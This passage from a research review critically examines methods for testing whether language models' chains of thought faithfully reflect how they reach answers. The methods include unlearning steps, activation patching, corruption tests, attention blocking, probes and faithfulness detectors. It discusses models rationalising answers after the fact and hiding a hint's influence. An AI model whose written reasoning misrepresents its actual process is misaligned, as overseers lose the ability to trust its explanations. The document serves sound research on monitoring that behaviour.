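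The yes-or-no versions of these tests scored far lower. Filler replacement fell from 0.824 to 0.008 on fact-checking with Qwen, and Zaman and Srivastava conclude that scores based on probabilities are more diagnostic. They may be right, but the formula counts a tie as a failure, and yes-or-no scores tie whenever both explanations change the answer or neither does. If replacing either explanation had a 5% chance of changing the answer, the matching one would win by luck in about 4.8% of pairs (0.05 × 0.95). Even at 50%, it would win in only 25%, so 0.5 is not a fair chance level for a yes-or-no test. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately would show whether such a test carried any information.

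Zaman and Srivastava also doubt that all their edits worked. They checked whether each edited copy predicted its matching explanation better than the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because the new claims conflicted with well-known facts about capital cities. If an edit failed, the "matching" explanation may not match how that copy reached its answer. Even passing the check is limited evidence, because a model will predict a sentence well if the prompt has just stated the same thing, whether or not the model used that fact to answer.

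### Unlearning a step

Deleting a sentence from a rationale leaves the model's knowledge intact. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) try to remove the knowledge instead. They have a model write a chain of thought, then train a copy of the model to be less likely to generate one of the steps. They then ask the copy for its answer without any chain of thought. If the answer changes, they conclude that the step reflected knowledge the model was using. They count a rationale as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer.

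They compared this with a corruption test in which another model inserted a mistake into one step. The table gives the share of questions on which each method changed the answer.

| Dataset | LLaMA-3-8B, unlearning | LLaMA-3-8B, mistake | Phi-3, unlearning | Phi-3, mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (science) | 40% | 16% | 39% | 28% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 44% | 18% | 46% | 38% |
| Sports statements | 29% | 30% | 54% | 52% |
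| StrategyQA (multistep facts) | 31% | 32% | 22% | 50% |

Unlearning changed many more answers than inserting mistakes did on the science questions, but fewer than half as many for Phi-3 on StrategyQA. The two methods also give different results for which datasets produce the most faithful rationales.

All these figures cover only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, so deleting the whole rationale would change none of the answers. Yet up to 71% of the rationales counted as faithful under unlearning, with the highest figure coming from a smaller LLaMA model on StrategyQA.

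These results are compatible because the methods test different things. Deletion tests whether the model's answer depends on the written text, while unlearning tests whether the facts in the text support the answer the model gives without it. A rationale could correctly state why the model favoured an answer without having helped produce that answer.

Unlearning has side effects, however. Tutek and colleagues report that it barely affected accuracy on a general exam and left about 97.5% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers to unrelated questions unchanged. But a rationale had about five steps, the training ran for five rounds per step, and a rationale passed if the answer changed after any round. If a 2.5% chance of accidental change applied once per step, about 12% of rationales would pass by accident. If it applied independently in every round, about 47% would.

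*Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of unlearning by having the model unlearn control text. On average, unlearning a step changed LLaMA-3-8B's answer to 36.3% of questions, compared with 22.1% for an irrelevant sentence of similar length and 24.7% for the original step with its words shuffled. In one case, the model stopped choosing eyeglasses as an object that refracts light after it unlearned a sentence about things taking decades to decompose.

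Unlearning an irrelevant sentence therefore produced about three-fifths of the effect. The model probably didn't unlearn the real step by accident, since unlearning the irrelevant sentence lowered that step's likelihood only 11% as much as targeting the step did. The gap between real steps and placebos was much smaller still for a 70-billion-parameter model. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more alternative routes to an answer, but they didn't test this. They also caution that subtracting the placebo's effect may not isolate the real step's effect exactly, because unlearning some sentences disturbs a model more than unlearning others.

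Tutek and colleagues call their rate a lower bound on faithfulness, since a model with two good reasons may keep its answer after losing one. The placebo results undermine this claim, because side effects push the rate up. Tutek and colleagues also found that stronger unlearning changed more answers, with a correlation of 0.935, and took this as evidence that the rationales were faithful, but stronger damage of any kind would probably change more answers too.

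Participants rated how well each step supported the answer, but their ratings gave little independent confirmation, with a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the step. Unlearning also suits facts better than arithmetic, so it would be hard to use on a step such as "17 times 24 is 408".

### Swapping activations

Researchers can also change the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer, without changing the text or the weights. *Activation patching* replaces some activations with those from a different run.

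Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, run a model on a prompt with a rationale and on one without. At one layer, they replace the activations for the rationale's tokens with activations from the run without a rationale. They measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls, and call this drop $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$. They repeat the swap on an equal number of random tokens outside the rationale to get $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$. Apart from adjustments for very small drops, their CoT Mediation Index is:

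$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$

If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. On StrategyQA, the index averaged 0.082 across the layers of Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4, and zero for Qwen3-4B.

As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge, a low index doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored the rationale. Earlier layers may have copied the useful information to other tokens before the swap. Deletion avoids this problem by removing the text from every layer, so a rationale could matter greatly in a deletion test and still score zero on the index at most layers.

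The paper's experiments provide little evidence about models' own reasoning. The StrategyQA "rationales" were facts and evidence supplied with the dataset. The TruthfulQA prompts contained only the phrase "Let's think step by step" and an answer, with no rationale, so we should expect scores near zero. The paper nevertheless describes these scores as near-total bypass.

The GSM8K prompts did contain worked solutions, but the model was DialoGPT-large, which was built for conversation. Given only the question, it assigned the correct answer a probability below 1% on all 20 problems. The experimenters supplied the answers, so the scores can't show how the model reached them.

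The swap also uses the same token positions in two prompts of different lengths. The final answer in the shorter prompt is at the positions where the rationale starts in the longer one. The swap may therefore insert information about the answer instead of only removing the rationale.

### Tracking confidence after a corruption

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, stay closer to an ordinary corruption test. They change one step, delete everything after it and look at the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Let $LD$ be the correct answer's logit minus that of its best rival, divided by a constant for each model. Their score is:

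$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|}$

If a corruption cuts the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If the margin grows from 4 to 6, the score is −50. Ye and colleagues introduce the constant to make models comparable, but it cancels out because it appears in every term.

| Model | Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
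| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

Gemma got 99% of the logic puzzles right, but its margin grew by about half when a step was wrong and the later steps were missing. An experimenter who checked only the final answer would probably see no change and conclude that the text had no effect. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had worked out its answers in advance and rationalised them afterwards. But if the rationale had no influence, the score would be near zero. The original text evidently made Gemma less confident than the corrupted text did.

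The wording of the corruptions might explain part of this. One of them changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". The negative wording could push a model towards answering "False", which is the correct answer to the paper's sample puzzle. The other two models didn't show the effect, so Gemma would have to be unusually sensitive to the wording. Scoring puzzles with true and false answers separately would help to test this.

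Leakage again makes the high GSM8K scores hard to interpret. The solutions end with a line such as "She makes 9 × 2 = 18 dollars", followed by the answer. Each edit deleted everything after the corrupted step, so it always removed a statement of the answer. A score of 97 could come from losing the calculation, the stated answer or both.

The paper also reports a "reasoning horizon", the step whose corruption has the largest effect. This step falls 70% to 85% of the way through a solution, and the paper suggests that developers could cut the steps after it. But for Llama and DeepSeek on the logic puzzles, the horizon was step 16 of 16, which leaves nothing to cut. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect late in a solution may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough.

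### Blocking attention

Jia and colleagues tried to separate the model's two routes from question to answer, one direct and one through the rationale. They stopped the answer's tokens from attending to the question, or to the rationale, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the answer probabilities changed. A large change after blocking the rationale should mean that the model needed it.

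Blocking the question isn't quite the same as deleting it, because the rationale's activations remain, and the model computed those with access to the question. In the pencil problem, the activations for step 1 might carry the number 38, even though the sentence doesn't mention it. The model could then answer correctly with the question blocked but fail with it deleted.

Jia and colleagues checked the measure on two models, using graduate-level science questions on which a hint had changed the answer. Four judge models rated 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's rationales as acknowledging the hint's influence, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Jia and colleagues therefore treated Qwen as more faithful and expected blocking its rationale to have the larger effect, but the effect was smaller than for the DeepSeek model.

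They take this as a sign that the measure is unreliable, but the result makes sense if a model can openly acknowledge a hint in its rationale without needing the rationale to answer. When the model can't access the rationale, the hint is still in the prompt, so a model that follows the professor can still read the professor's answer there.

A gradient-based measure ranked the models as expected. It estimates how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change at each token, then calculates the rationale's share of the total sensitivity. But there were only two models, so an uninformative measure would have had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. Jia and colleagues also found that the divergence behaved erratically when a model was nearly certain of its answer, while the gradient measure changed more smoothly. However, sensitivity to tiny changes may not predict the effect of deleting a whole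 sentence.

Their training experiments provide a better check, because they knew what they had changed. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems with hints, using several methods that discourage it from going straight from the question to the answer. The gradient measure then showed less dependence on the question and more on the rationale than after ordinary training, and the rationales mentioned the hint more often. The check isn't fully independent, since some of the methods act on the same gradients or attention links that the measures track.

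### When answers form inside the model

The dispute over post-hoc reasoning is partly about when the model reaches its answer, which researchers can investigate by looking for the answer in the model's activations. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models small problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a value from a model's activations, for every token position and layer.

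In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe could identify A only 17.9% of the time before the model began its chain of thought, but at least 97% of the time once the chain was under way. It could identify B, which takes one addition, about half the time beforehand and always afterwards. Eight other models showed the same pattern. On these problems, the models seem to have worked out the answers as they wrote.

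A value can be readable from a model's activations without being used, so Kudo and colleagues also patched in activations from a different problem and checked whether the answer switched to that problem's answer. It often did when they patched the written steps, but patching the question had little effect. The partly formed value of B in the question had almost no influence on the B that Qwen later wrote, although some other models showed a weak effect.

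This experiment largely avoids the answer-line problem. The chain ends with "A = 1 + 5, A =", so the 6 has not yet appeared and the model can't copy it. It has to add 1 to a number it wrote earlier.

The problems are artificial, and the models had three worked examples to imitate. Kudo and colleagues note that the results may differ on tasks that don't need written steps. They cite Kyle Cox's finding that a probe could predict the final answer to sports questions before the reasoning began.

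Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after a chain of thought. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

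The two runs had many features in common, and removing those lowered the probability much more than removing random ones. But the amount of overlap predicted the size of the drop poorly. A case with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median drop, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Some of the influential concepts also never appeared in the written reasoning, so deleting text could not have tested them.

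These features may leak the answer too. Wang and colleagues compared activations at the point where the model gives its answer, and only on questions where both runs gave the same answer. Some of the shared features may represent "the answer is B". Removing them would lower the probability of B regardless of the reasoning that led to it, much as deleting an answer line does.

### Checking the detectors on new data

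Some researchers train *detectors*, programs that label a rationale as faithful or unfaithful. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) used 14,996 pieces of reasoning from eight models to test whether detectors still work on new subjects, models or languages. Every existing detector they tested lost at least 0.15 in AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen faithful rationale above an unfaithful one. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48 in another language, which is no better than guessing.

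They also counted how often a detector changed its verdict after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase. More than 80% of this instability came from random variation between runs. A single verdict from a detector is therefore weak evidence, even on familiar data.

The paper's own detector, SIFT, follows how a model's activations change as it reasons. SIFT scored 0.72 on a combined measure of stability and sensitivity. The best single run of an existing detector scored 0.67, and four combined runs of an existing detector scored 0.71. SIFT gave no verdict on 51% of the rationales. The paper credits SIFT with reducing instability caused by changed data, but it reports that instability as 0.074 for SIFT and 0.050 for an existing detector.

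These results depend on the labels being right. Nobody could observe the true process, so the labels came from planted cues or expert judgement. Mohammad and colleagues also treat reordering the steps as harmless, although they acknowledge that an edit may change the computation without changing the label.

The paper also proves that if two processes respond identically to every edit in a test, such as a deletion test, no score based only on those responses can tell them apart, because the score has the same inputs for both. Suppose one model reads 408 from step 1 and multiplies silently only when that step is missing, while another always multiplies silently. Both answer 370 after every deletion, so more deletion results won't separate them. Changing 408 to 418 and removing the later steps might separate them, because only the first model would be likely to answer 380.

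### Where the evidence converges and conflicts

The methods agree best on problems that a model can't solve without writing out steps. Kudo and colleagues found that probes could decode the answer from the activations only as the model wrote its steps. Garcia found much the same from the model's outputs, by forcing answers at successive points in GSM8K solutions. Probes and forced answers can each mislead, but for different reasons, so their agreement is stronger evidence than another result from either method.

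Other results appear to conflict because the experimenters measured different things. Ye and colleagues and Jia and Mu both corrupted steps in GSM8K solutions for Gemma-2-9B and deleted what followed. Ye and colleagues checked the model's next answer immediately and found that it had lost 61.5% of its margin. Jia and Mu let the model continue writing, and it seldom ended with a wrong answer. Gemma seems to have needed the missing work to answer immediately, but could usually redo it when allowed to keep writing.

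For knowledge questions, the evidence is unsettled. Deleting text from a rationale often leaves the answer unchanged, though unlearning suggests that some of that text still described knowledge the model was using. But unlearning irrelevant sentences produced much of the same effect, and unlearning and inserting mistakes give different results about which rationales matter. The internal methods can't yet serve as a standard for judging deletion tests because their results vary with the model, the control and the layer.

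Probing and activation patching can still help explain an ambiguous result. Suppose the model answers 370 when given only the question, and the experimenter wants to know whether it calculates 408 internally first. A probe could look for 408 in the activations. If it finds the number, the experimenter could test whether the model uses it by patching in the corresponding activations from a problem about 19 boxes of 22 pencils, which makes 418. If the answer changes to 380, the model was subtracting 38 from a product it had calculated internally.
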